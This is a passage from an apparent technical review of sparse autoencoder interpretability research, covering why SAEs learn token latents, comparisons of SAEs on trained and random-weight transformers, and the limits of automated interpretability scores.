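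The training examples also include lone tokens, because the first token of each text has only the start marker before it. Dooms and Wilhelm trained their own SAEs on texts of 256 tokens, so about one example in 256 was a lone token.

If frequency shapes the dictionary, SAEs should reconstruct common tokens better than rare ones. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this on Bloom's SAEs for layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 small. In all three layers, the reconstruction error for lone tokens fell as their frequency in OpenWebText rose. Common tokens also activated fewer latents. In their account, the most common tokens each have their own latent, while less common tokens share one with others of similar meaning. The latent for "weeks", "months" and "years" would be an example.

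The trend was weaker for bigrams. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest this is because fewer bigrams are very common, and the very common ones consist of common tokens, which the SAE already reconstructs well. Bigrams with low error included " of the" and " in the".

These results are correlations, and common tokens differ from rare ones in ways besides frequency. For instance, squared error depends on the length of the activation vector, so part of the trend could arise if common tokens had shorter vectors.

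### Activations stay close to those of the last token alone

The comparison between the token and the legal argument assumed that both latents remove the same amount of error per occurrence. In practice the token's latent may remove much more. If an SAE approximates an activation $x$ by a multiple of a single direction $u$, the smallest possible squared error is

$$\min_c \lVert x - c\,u \rVert_2^2 = \lVert x \rVert_2^2 \,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

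where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $u$. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the activation can remove 64 percent of its squared length, and one with a similarity of 0.2 can remove only 4 percent. With these invented values, the token's latent would remove 16 times as much error per occurrence, and its total advantage would grow from a factor of 1,000 to 16,000.

Dooms and Wilhelm tested how closely activations from real prompts resemble those of single tokens. They ran 38,000 prompts through several models and, at each layer, compared the residual stream vector at the last position with the vectors that individual tokens produce on their own. The most similar single-token vector had a very high cosine similarity to the prompt's vector in every model and layer. The vector for the prompt's last token alone was often nearly as similar.

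The control was the similarity to the vector for the prompt's first token. This control is useful because all the vectors in a layer may share a large component, which would make any two look similar. An SAE can reconstruct a shared component with its decoder bias, without any latents, so only similarity above the control level would help explain why training produces token latents.

A stricter test is whether the last token's own vector is the closest of all the lone-token vectors. It was more than 20 percent of the time, at every layer, when Dooms and Wilhelm also counted tokens that differed only in capitalization or spaces as matches. This held even for Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary is so large that a random guess would almost never be right. Still, in as many as 80 percent of cases the closest vector belonged to a different token, so context often has a considerable effect.

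Much of that effect seems to come from nearby words. Dooms and Wilhelm cut texts down to their last few tokens and compared the activations in GPT-2 small with those for the full text. The last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full-text activations well throughout the network. This would explain why SAEs learn latents for bigrams and other short n-grams as well as for single tokens.

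Even when similarity is high, the rest of the context can matter to the model. The small remaining difference could contain the name of a person mentioned a page earlier, which the model may need for its next prediction. But the SAE's loss depends on the size of the difference, not on how the model uses it.

### How a sparsity penalty favors a stable cue

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* presents a mathematical argument that does not depend on frequency. It concerns text in which a model reasons step by step, where words like "wait" often appear. The word is the same each time, but the reasoning around it can take many forms. The paper represents an activation from such text as

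$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The term $a\,v_1$ is the cue, which always has the same direction and strength. The term $b\,g$ is the variation between pieces of reasoning. It is random and spreads evenly over the other $k - 1$ directions, with an average squared length of $b^2$.

Now suppose that an SAE already has a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each of the $k$ directions. For each activation it chooses latent values $z$ that minimize the squared error plus the L1 penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. Because the directions are perpendicular, it can choose each value separately. For the cue, it minimizes $(z_1 - a)^2 + \lambda |z_1|$, which gives

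$$z_1 = \max(a - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

The penalty shrinks every other latent by $\lambda/2$ as well, and sets it to zero if the activation's component in that direction is smaller than this. Each of these components has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so when there are many directions, few components exceed the threshold. The theorem gives an upper limit on how much of the variation survives:

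$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \leq b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the variation are equally large on average, and let $\lambda = 0.4$ and the variation cover 100 directions. The cue's latent is then $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, which keeps 64 percent of the cue's squared length. For the variation, $u = 0.4 \times 10 / 2 = 2$, so by the theorem the latents keep at most 5.4 percent. The exact figure under the same Gaussian model is about 1.2 percent.

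The result depends strongly on the number of directions:

| Directions in the variation | $u$ | Upper limit on variation kept | Exact value | Cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 64% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% | 64% |

The paper proves a similar result for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents instead of using a penalty. They nearly always keep the cue in this example, because it is much larger than any single component of the variation. But the limit on how much variation they keep is weaker. With 100 directions and five active latents, the theorem's upper bound is 63 percent of the variation, and the actual share is a little under a quarter. TopK SAEs suppress the variation strongly only when there are far more directions than active latents.

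The same reasoning could apply to any token, because its embedding, like the cue, is the same at every occurrence, while the layers add something different each time. But the model's assumption that these additions are random noise with no preferred direction is a strong one, since real contexts have structure. If a legal context always added the same vector, that vector would be a stable cue too, and an SAE could represent it with one latent.

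The argument also does not show which latents training would create, because it assumes a perfect dictionary and addresses only which latents would be active. The paper presents the theory only as motivation for its experiments, which test whether inserting a few tokens into other text activates supposed reasoning latents.

### A test with known features

Nobody knows the full list of true features in a language model, so researchers can't check which ones an SAE has missed. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the other three kinds of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

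The directions in this experiment had frequencies ranging from about one example in 316,000 to one in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With this distribution, the most frequent 8 percent of directions account for about 55 percent of all activations, and the most frequent 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. The rarer half contributes less than 1 percent, so an SAE could leave out all 1,600 of those directions and its loss would barely change.

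Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which every direction was equally frequent, and TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. Both versions had the same number of directions and the same average number active, so the drop to 43 percent in the other version is good evidence that unequal frequencies can prevent an SAE from finding rare features.

The other three architectures recovered almost nothing even with equal frequencies. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 directions, where a direction counts as found if a decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Unequal frequencies cannot explain this failure, because these SAEs recovered more directions when frequencies were unequal, presumably because a few directions were then common enough to stand out. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer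 alternative solutions.

TopK's advantage may be specific to such artificial data. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with partly frozen random weights remained competitive with fully trained ones for TopK as well as for the other architectures. Results on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated, also vary between papers. Korznikov and colleagues found the poorest recovery with Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations from smaller parts of their dictionary as well as from the whole. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best of the five types they trained, but they did not train plain TopK SAEs. The number of features an SAE recovers therefore seems to depend on the training setup as well as the data.

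The artificial data contain only directions with different frequencies, without tokens or contexts. They support the claim that training favors frequent features, but the claim that token identity is the main frequent feature in language models depends on the measurements of text and activations.

### Changing the frequencies

Researchers have measured the imbalance in text and the similarity between full activations and those of single tokens. The claim that these properties cause the token latents in real dictionaries is still an inference, and Dooms and Wilhelm call it a hypothesis. A more direct test would keep the language model fixed, change how much each pattern counts in SAE training, and see whether the latents change.

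Muhamed, Diab and Smith come close to this in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024). They took an SAE for layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2b and trained one copy further on general web text and another on 13.9 million tokens of web text that a search method had selected for similarity to physics papers. For each latent, they then listed the ten tokens whose logits its decoder vector raised most. The physics copy's lists included many more of the tokens that were rare in the physics papers, often technical terms.

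Since both copies came from the same SAE and were applied to the same model, the difference must come from the text used in the additional training. But the experiment measured which tokens the latents promote as output, and a latent does not have to activate on the token it promotes. The experiment also compared two kinds of text, so it does not show whether frequency determines the balance between token latents and context latents.

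Muhamed and colleagues also changed the averaging itself. Instead of the mean loss over $N$ examples, they used a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L}_t = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch, so examples that the SAE reconstructs badly count for more. With $t = 1$, an example with a loss of 3 has $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much influence on the next training step as one with a loss of 1. Muhamed and colleagues report that large values of $t$ balance common and rare concepts better but give less precise control over individual concepts. This supports the view that ordinary averaging is part of why SAEs represent rare patterns poorly.

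Neither experiment counted token latents. Researchers could test the frequency argument by reducing the weight of common tokens in the loss and then repeating Dooms and Wilhelm's lone-token test on the new dictionary. If the argument is right, fewer latents should respond to those tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm tried a different intervention. They added a lookup table, separate from the dictionary, that supplies a vector for each token, which leaves less error for a token latent to remove.

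## What do sparse autoencoders find in transformers with random weights?

If frequent tokens are enough to produce token latents, an SAE should also learn token latents from a transformer with random weights. Such a transformer still gives each token its own embedding, so common tokens in ordinary text produce recurring patterns in its activations. Researchers have compared random and trained models on English text, board games and protein sequences. They found latents for single tokens in random language models and in a random protein model. The random models' latents score as well as those of trained models on some measures but not on others.

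### A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of a transformer with only one layer. Shuffling only rearranges the numbers within a weight matrix, so the shuffled and trained models have the same mix of large and small weights.

Besides the latent for "file", the SAE for the shuffled model had latents for "span", "nature" and the period. Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers could not find interpretations of these latents that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

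However, the median automated score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. The researchers used simulation scoring on 60 new examples per latent, with Anthropic's language model Claude 2 as both explainer and scorer.

To see why, Bricken and colleagues divided the latents into two groups. They called a latent single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from the latent's highest activation range. The shuffled model had more of these latents, and they fired more consistently on the same token even when their activation was weak, which made them easy to explain and predict. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher. The shuffled model's scored about as low as the trained model's individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

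Human ratings were higher for the trained model. A rater gave each latent up to 14 points for how confident, consistent and specific its interpretation was. Up to 3 of these points depended on whether the tokens the latent promotes as output fit the interpretation, and latents in the shuffled model earned none of these 3. So part of the gap comes from the latents' effects on output, which the automated activation score does not measure.

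Bricken and colleagues also tested output effects separately. They gave Claude a latent's explanation and 100 tokens, and asked which tokens could plausibly come next after the latent fired. Half of the tokens were among those whose logits the latent raises most, and the rest were random. Claude's median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained model's latents, 53 percent for the trained model's neurons and 50 percent, the level of chance, for the shuffled model's latents. The researchers note that the shuffled model's result is unsurprising, because random weights connect each of its latents to the output, so a latent for "file" promotes an arbitrary set of tokens.

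Researchers can also compare two models by matching their dictionaries. For each decoder vector in one dictionary, they find the highest cosine similarity with any vector in the other, then average these values. A member of the team later recalled in an online discussion, without the data at hand, that the average was above 0.95 for two dictionaries for the same trained model, and below 0.3 when one dictionary was for a trained model and the other for a randomized model.

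The latents could respond to the same things despite the low figure. Randomizing the weights changes the direction that represents each token, so two latents for "file" would have unrelated decoder vectors even if they fired at exactly the same positions in the text. Some similarity also arises by chance. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.16 to any given vector.

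### Five versions of each Pythia model

A one-layer transformer can compute little, so the result might not hold for larger models. Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomized, including embeddings:** the researchers redrew every parameter from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it belonged to.
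- **Re-randomized, excluding embeddings:** they did the same but kept the trained embeddings and the trained unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream vector into logits.
- **Step 0:** the model as it was at initialization, before any training.
- **Control:** the trained model, with fresh Gaussian noise in place of the embedding at every position.

Training changes the size of a model's weights as well as their arrangement, so comparing a trained model with step 0 mixes the two effects. Redrawing the weights with the same mean and variance keeps their size roughly fixed. The version with trained embeddings still contains something learned, because training can give related words similar embeddings. Among the random versions, only step 0 and the fully re-randomized model contain nothing learned from text about how tokens relate.

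The control shows what scores an SAE and an explainer achieve when the activations contain no information about the text.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public dataset for training language models. They covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. Each SAE had 32 active latents per token and an expansion factor of 64, which gives 32,768 latents per layer in the smallest model and 262,144 in the largest. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write and test explanations of them.

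### Interpretability scores by size and layer

The trained model and the three random versions had similar fuzzing scores, all far from the control's chance-level scores. Detection scores showed a similar pattern.

Fuzzing AUROC rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as dictionaries grow, because each latent in a small dictionary has to cover more of the input. All models used the same expansion factor, so the larger models also had larger dictionaries, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of model size and dictionary size.

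Scores fell with depth in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but did not decline overall in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's scores appeared to fall in the later layers, where one might expect its most abstract latents. Low scores there may only mean that these latents are harder to describe.

A sample of 100 latents is enough to compare averages but can miss a rare kind of latent. Suppose 1 percent of the latents in a trained model represented abstract concepts and no random model had any such latents. That would be more than 2,600 latents in one layer of Pythia-6.9B, but a sample of 100 would include none of them 37 percent of the time. Even if it included one or two, they would hardly change the average.

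The results did not depend much on the SAE settings. Heap and colleagues varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128 on Pythia-160M, tried 16 active latents as well as 32, and found the same ordering of the versions. For two of the models, training the SAEs on ten times as much data also made little difference.

A much smaller SAE on Pythia-1B, with an expansion factor of 2 and only four active latents, had clearly worse reconstructions, but its interpretability scores stayed close to those of the larger SAEs. Scores did fall when the SAEs were severely undertrained, on only a million tokens. They were slightly lower in the earliest layers and dropped sharply with depth.

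### Reconstruction and the loss-recovered metric

Heap and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance and by the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction. On both measures, the random versions generally scored closer to the trained model than to the control, which often scored far lower. Reconstruction errors tended to fall with depth in the trained and random models and to rise in the control. The researchers' tentative explanation is that a few latents cannot summarize Gaussian noise well because it has less structure than any other distribution with the same mean and variance.

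Being closer to the trained model than to the control is a weak standard, because the control's activations contain no information about the text. A random model could meet it even if sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations noticeably worse than a trained model's.

The step-0 model differed more from the trained model than the re-randomized models did, most clearly in the sum of the latents' activations in the larger models. Heap and colleagues speculate that this is because training changes the magnitude of the weights. If so, a researcher who used only step 0 as a null model could mistake an effect of weight magnitude for evidence of learned features.

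Another common measure of SAE quality is loss recovered. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, let the model continue, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. For comparison, they also replace the activations with zeros. If $L_{\text{orig}}$, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ and $L_{\text{zero}}$ are the model's prediction losses in the three cases, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

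Suppose a trained model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.4 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations and to 11.0 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 95 percent of the loss.

A random transformer predicts very poorly with or without the SAE, so the formula for loss recovered does not measure anything useful. Guessing evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. Suppose a random model has a loss of 10.90, and replacing its activations with zeros changes the loss to 10.83. If the SAE's reconstructions gave a loss of 10.89, that would count as 86 percent recovered. A loss of 10.85 would count as 29 percent, although all these predictions are about equally useless.

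Heap and colleagues therefore consider the metric meaningful only for the trained model. It is the only standard measure they used that tests whether a reconstruction preserves what the model does, so the comparison with random models has to rely on measures that ignore the model's predictions.

### Token entropy and individual latents

Token entropy distinguishes trained models from models with random weights better than the interpretability scores do. It rises with depth in the trained models but stays lower in the random ones. The control has high entropy throughout because its latents have no stable token vectors to respond to.

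The control's result also shows that high entropy alone does not indicate abstraction. A latent that fires on many tokens may represent a general concept or have no recognizable pattern. To tell these cases apart, Heap and colleagues compared each latent's entropy with its fuzzing AUROC in several layers of Pythia-6.9B.

In the random models, latents that fired on a wider range of tokens (higher entropy) generally had explanations that predicted their activations less well (lower scores). In the control, entropy was high, scores were low, and the two were unrelated. The pattern was weaker in the trained model, which also had latents that fired on many different tokens but whose written explanations still predicted their activations well.

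The table gives one example latent from each version of Pythia-6.9B except the control. The examples were published with the paper, and their explanations are shortened here.

| Version | Layer | Where the latent fires most strongly | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 8 | "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic agencies | economic concepts, development and business |
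| Step 0 | 4 | "papers", meaning sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents | the word "papers", often for written documents |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 28 | "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov" | nouns or adjectives in various contexts |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 20 | "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark" | people or entities with authority over something |

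All three latents from random models fire on one token regardless of what it means. The "lat" latent is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model, so token identity is still easy to read near the end of the random network. The explanation of the "Stark" latent names authority, which is unrelated to the token that triggers it, so someone who read only the explanation would think the random model represented that concept.

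The trained model also has latents with poor explanations. For example, one latent in layer 12 fires most strongly on parts of "JDK6", a symbol in a mathematical text and pieces of a file path. Its explanation is a long list of punctuation marks and grammatical elements. These examples illustrate the difference in entropy, but there are too few to show how common each kind of latent is.

### How the claim changed between versions

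Heap and colleagues first posted the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In that version, they wrote that SAEs do not always distinguish trained from random models, and suggested that SAEs therefore give only limited insight into the structure a model has learned. They thought many latents probably reflect the statistics of the text and the model's architecture.

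The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 has a new title that focuses on the metrics. Heap and colleagues now conclude that high average interpretability scores do not by themselves show that an SAE has found learned features. They explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. They recommend routinely testing random models and developing measures of how abstract a latent is.

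The evidence supports the narrower claim better. The entropy results, which were already in the first version, indicate that latents from trained and random models differ even where their average scores are similar. The experiments also cover only one model family and one text dataset, and use only one language model to write the explanations.

### Known facts about a chessboard

Latents get high automated scores if they have any consistent trigger that a language model can describe. If researchers know in advance what the latents should represent, they can test for that instead. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, did this with transformers trained on written records of chess and Othello games. At every point in a game, simple rules determine facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on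 F3.

One of their measures, coverage, treats each latent as a detector for such facts. For each fact, they find the latent whose activity matches it best, then average the quality of these matches over all facts.

As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on versions of the two transformers with random weights. Their post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, reports that the best coverage any SAE reached at layer 6 was substantially higher for the trained models than for the random ones.

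The current token is a poor predictor of most facts about a chess board. A knight that moves to F3 may still be there ten moves later, when the text describes other pieces' moves. A latent for "knight on F3" has to stay active that whole time, so one that fires only on the move to F3 would miss most of it.

The same comparison included a baseline that used the activations of the trained models' MLP neurons directly, without an SAE. For Othello, these neurons performed surprisingly well. The trained model's advantage over the random model therefore shows that training put information about the board into the activations, but an SAE was not always needed to read it.

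### A protein model with shuffled weights

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) draws the sharpest contrast between tokens and learned concepts. It studies ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model with six layers. The model treats each amino acid in a protein's chain as a token, so nearly all its tokens are one of 20 amino acids.

They trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each layer and compared the latents with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins annotated by experts. The concepts include binding sites, structural patterns and domains, which are sections of a protein with their own structure or function. The measure of agreement was an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

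$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of a latent's activations that fall within the concept. Recall is usually the share of the concept's amino acids on which the latent fires, but this would penalize latents that are more specific than the annotation. For example, one latent fires on two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but its recall would be 0.011 and its F1 score 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count the share of domains in which the latent fires at least once, which gives this latent a recall and F1 of 1.

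A latent matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The trained model had up to 2,548 matching latents in a layer, compared with at most 46 matching neurons.

Simon and Zou then shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and bias vectors, trained new SAEs and repeated the analysis. No latent matched any of the biological concepts, but hundreds were each strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. Since there are only 20 common types, many of these latents must have shared a type.

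Simon and Zou chose the shuffled model's SAEs from six combinations of settings per layer and the trained model's from 20, which put the shuffled model at a slight disadvantage. This could explain a small difference, but hardly one between thousands of matching latents and none. The threshold of 0.5 could also hide weaker associations with biological concepts in the shuffled model.

### Untrained Pythia-70M

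Heap and colleagues' Pythia experiments used the residual stream, which contains the current token's embedding directly. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on what each attention and MLP layer of Pythia-70M adds to the stream. For the trained model, almost all of these SAEs explained 80 to 90 percent of the variance in the layer's output. SAEs for the untrained step-0 model explained about the same share, so the similarity in reconstruction does not depend on the activation including the embedding.

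Solinsky and Pakhomov compare this with what an SAE could achieve on Gaussian noise. A vector in Pythia-70M has 512 entries and their SAE uses 32 latents at a time, so an SAE that copied 32 entries exactly would explain 32/512, or 6.25 percent, of the variance. They estimate that a larger dictionary would raise this only to about 6.35 percent.

This limit is too low, because the entries the SAE copies can vary with the input. If it has one latent for the positive direction of each entry and another for the negative, and copies the 32 entries largest in magnitude, it explains about 32 percent of the variance. That is still far below 80 percent, so the untrained model's activations must have a good deal of structure. Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute this structure to regularities in the distribution of tokens. In their view, training gives the activations a structure that is useful for producing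 language, rather than making them more predictable.

They call the latents of an untrained model "meaningless", by which they mean that no pattern a person could recognize connects the prompt to the latents or the latents to the output. The description fits the connection to the output, where Bricken and colleagues' test gave results at chance, but it fits the connection to the prompt less well, since a latent that fires on "papers" is recognizably connected to the prompt.

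Learning can add structure even to latents that depend only on the current token. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained an SAE on the trained Pythia-70M's embedding table, which contains no context. One of the SAE's latents responds most strongly to plural nouns for people and organizations, such as "traders", "fishermen" and "voters". As with the neuron that groups the forms of "title", this grouping must come from the model's training, because the initial embeddings are independent random vectors.

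### Where random models keep up

The studies differ in their models and SAEs, but the results follow the kind of measure closely.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Random model compared with trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | How well an explanation predicts activations | Higher median score |
| Heap and colleagues | Whether an explanation picks out the right tokens | Similar |
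| Solinsky and Pakhomov | Explained variance | Similar |
| Bricken and colleagues | How well an explanation predicts the promoted tokens | 50 percent (chance) against 74 percent |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Match with facts about the board | Substantially worse |
| Simon and Zou | Match with biological concepts | No latents against up to 2,548 per layer |

Latents from random transformers do about as well as latents from trained ones on tests where tracking the current token is enough, but they do worse on tests of something the token does not reveal, such as the position of a piece, the function of part of a protein or the effect of a latent on the output.

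The strongest evidence for this pattern comes from studies that applied two tests to the same dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model had the higher median score for predicting activations but scored at chance for predicting output. In Simon and Zou's shuffled model, hundreds of latents matched amino acids but none matched a biological concept. Differences in model size, type of SAE or training data cannot explain these contrasts, because each contrast is within a single random model.

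A test with known concepts can still have this problem. For example, researchers might search a language model with random weights for a latent that detects French text. Words like "les" and "dans" occur mostly in French, so a latent that responded to such tokens could match the concept fairly well without using any context. A concept such as "inside a quotation" would be a better test, because the same words occur inside and outside quotations.

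## Why do automated interpretability scores not separate trained from random?

Trained and random transformers can get similar average interpretability scores for three possible reasons. Token latents may be easy to describe whether the transformer is trained or random. Random networks may preserve patterns already in the text. The scores may also be too weak to distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one, even for a single trained model. All three could be true, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

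### Token latents are easy to describe

Logan Riggs, one of Cunningham's co-authors, gave the simplest explanation in an online discussion of the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper. SAEs trained on models with random weights still have latents that fire on a single token. These latents get high scores because the description "activates on this token" is easy for a language model to write and easy to check. Riggs noted that all the random-model latents sampled in the paper's appendix fired on a single token.

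If this is right, equal averages can hide different dictionaries. Let $q$ be the share of token latents, and let $S_{\text{token}}$ and $S_{\text{other}}$ be the average scores of the token latents and the rest. The overall average is

$$\bar{S} = q\,S_{\text{token}} + (1-q)\,S_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose that 40 percent of a trained model's latents are token latents, which score 0.95, and that the rest score 0.80. The average is 0.86. In a random model, suppose that 80 percent are token latents, which also score 0.95, and that the rest score only 0.55. The average is 0.87, because the larger share of token latents offsets the lower scores of the rest. These numbers are invented, but Bricken and colleagues found this pattern when they separated single-token latents from the rest in their one-layer transformers.

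Riggs's explanation also fits the control in which Heap and colleagues drew a new random embedding at every position. The SAEs in that control had no stable token vectors to learn from, and they scored near chance. But the noise also removed all other information about the text, so the result does not show that token latents in particular explain the random models' scores. A better test would keep the embeddings and shuffle the order of the tokens, which would destroy the context but preserve token identity. If Riggs is right, the random models' scores should barely change.

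Riggs's account needs one amendment, because the written explanations often do not name the token. In Heap and colleagues' published examples for Pythia-6.9B, a latent in the step-0 model fires on "Fest", but its explanation describes parts of proper nouns, surnames and foreign words. The explanation of a latent for "small" in a re-randomized model describes adjectives of size, and that of a latent for "tasks" describes jobs and responsibilities.

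Such broad explanations can still get good fuzzing scores, because a scorer given the explanation "adjectives of size" will accept "small" as correctly highlighted and reject almost any other highlighted word.

### Multiplication by a matrix preserves superposition

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations that concern the activations instead of the scoring. The input may already be in superposition, meaning that each vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, and random networks may preserve this structure. Alternatively, random networks may strengthen this structure or create it.

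Simple algebra supports the idea that they preserve it. Suppose that a list $z$ holds the strengths of many features, most of them near zero. A matrix $D$ has one column for each feature, giving its direction, and $\varepsilon$ is a little Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. The input and its product with any weight matrix $W$ are

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon, \qquad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by $W$ leaves the same features active with the same strengths. It changes their directions from the columns of $D$ to the columns of $WD$, and the noise covariance becomes $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$. This holds whether $W$ is trained or random, so an SAE trained on $Wx$ could find the same features as one trained on $x$, provided that $W$ doesn't map different directions too close together.

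Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tried a small neural network. They drew 10,000 samples of three features from a Lomax distribution, which mostly gives small values but occasionally very large ones. With their settings, a value exceeds 9 one time in ten and 99 one time in a hundred. One feature is therefore often much larger than the other two, so when they projected the samples to two dimensions, many points lay along three arms. They then passed the points through a network with random weights and one hidden layer of eight ReLU units. The arms remained, with fewer points between them than before.

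The arms survive for a simple reason. If the network has no biases, doubling the input doubles the output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad f(cx) = c\,f(x) \quad \text{for } c > 0$$

All points on a ray from the origin therefore land on another ray from the origin, so an arm that represents one feature at different strengths remains an arm. The formula does not guarantee the same for sums of features, because ReLU can treat two features together differently from each one alone.

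### Can a random network create sparse structure?

A larger toy experiment used 256-dimensional vectors built from 512 features, with about five active at a time. SAEs trained on these vectors recovered the true feature directions almost perfectly when they had enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty. Heap and colleagues then passed the vectors through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the output.

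The true directions in the output are unknown, so they used an indirect measure. They varied the sparsity penalty and recorded how sparse the latents could be at each level of explained variance. As a control, they repeated the procedure with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the original vectors.

SAEs described the superposed vectors far more sparsely than the noise, but the gap was small after both had passed through the random network. SAEs could therefore describe a random network's output fairly sparsely whether or not the input had any sparse features.

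This supports the idea that random networks create structure, but it also casts doubt on the measure. If noise passed through a random network looks almost as sparse as real features, a sparse description is poor evidence that any features are present. One possible contributor is that a ReLU network makes the outputs for different inputs more alike. In a wide random network without biases, two inputs at right angles produce outputs with a cosine similarity of about 0.32. A single latent can represent part of what the outputs share without representing any feature of the input.

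Heap and colleagues also applied the procedure to Pythia's embedding matrices and to GloVe vectors, an older set of word vectors based on which words occur near each other. For GloVe, the gap between the word vectors and matching Gaussian noise was smaller than in the artificial data. Both became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. These experiments used one random seed, compared with ten for the artificial data.

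In the tests on word vectors, each word appeared in the training data only once, whereas a common token appears thousands of times in running text. That repetition alone can produce token latents, as it does in the step-0 models, whose embeddings are random.

Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating structure matters more. Their noise control suggests that creating structure is not enough for a high interpretability score. A network given noise as input may produce activations with a sparse description, but the latents have no consistent relation to words, so no explanation helps predict when they activate. The control used trained weights, so it is only indirect evidence about random networks.

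If random networks preserve the structure of their input, that could also explain why random models did poorly on board games. Heap and colleagues point out that many meaningful concepts in language are rare and tied to particular words, such as "serendipitous". In chess, a useful concept such as a fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, need not match anything sparse in the input. Preserving the input's structure would then preserve many concepts in language but few in chess.

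### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

If the scores are weak in general, they should also fail to detect a poor SAE on a trained language model. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by leaving the language model intact and limiting what the SAE could learn. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every decoder vector keeps its random starting value. The encoder still learns when to use each vector.
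- **Frozen encoder:** every encoder row keeps its random starting value, which largely determines the inputs that activate the latent. Training can still adjust the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** decoder vectors start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Each value is an average over three training runs.

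| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

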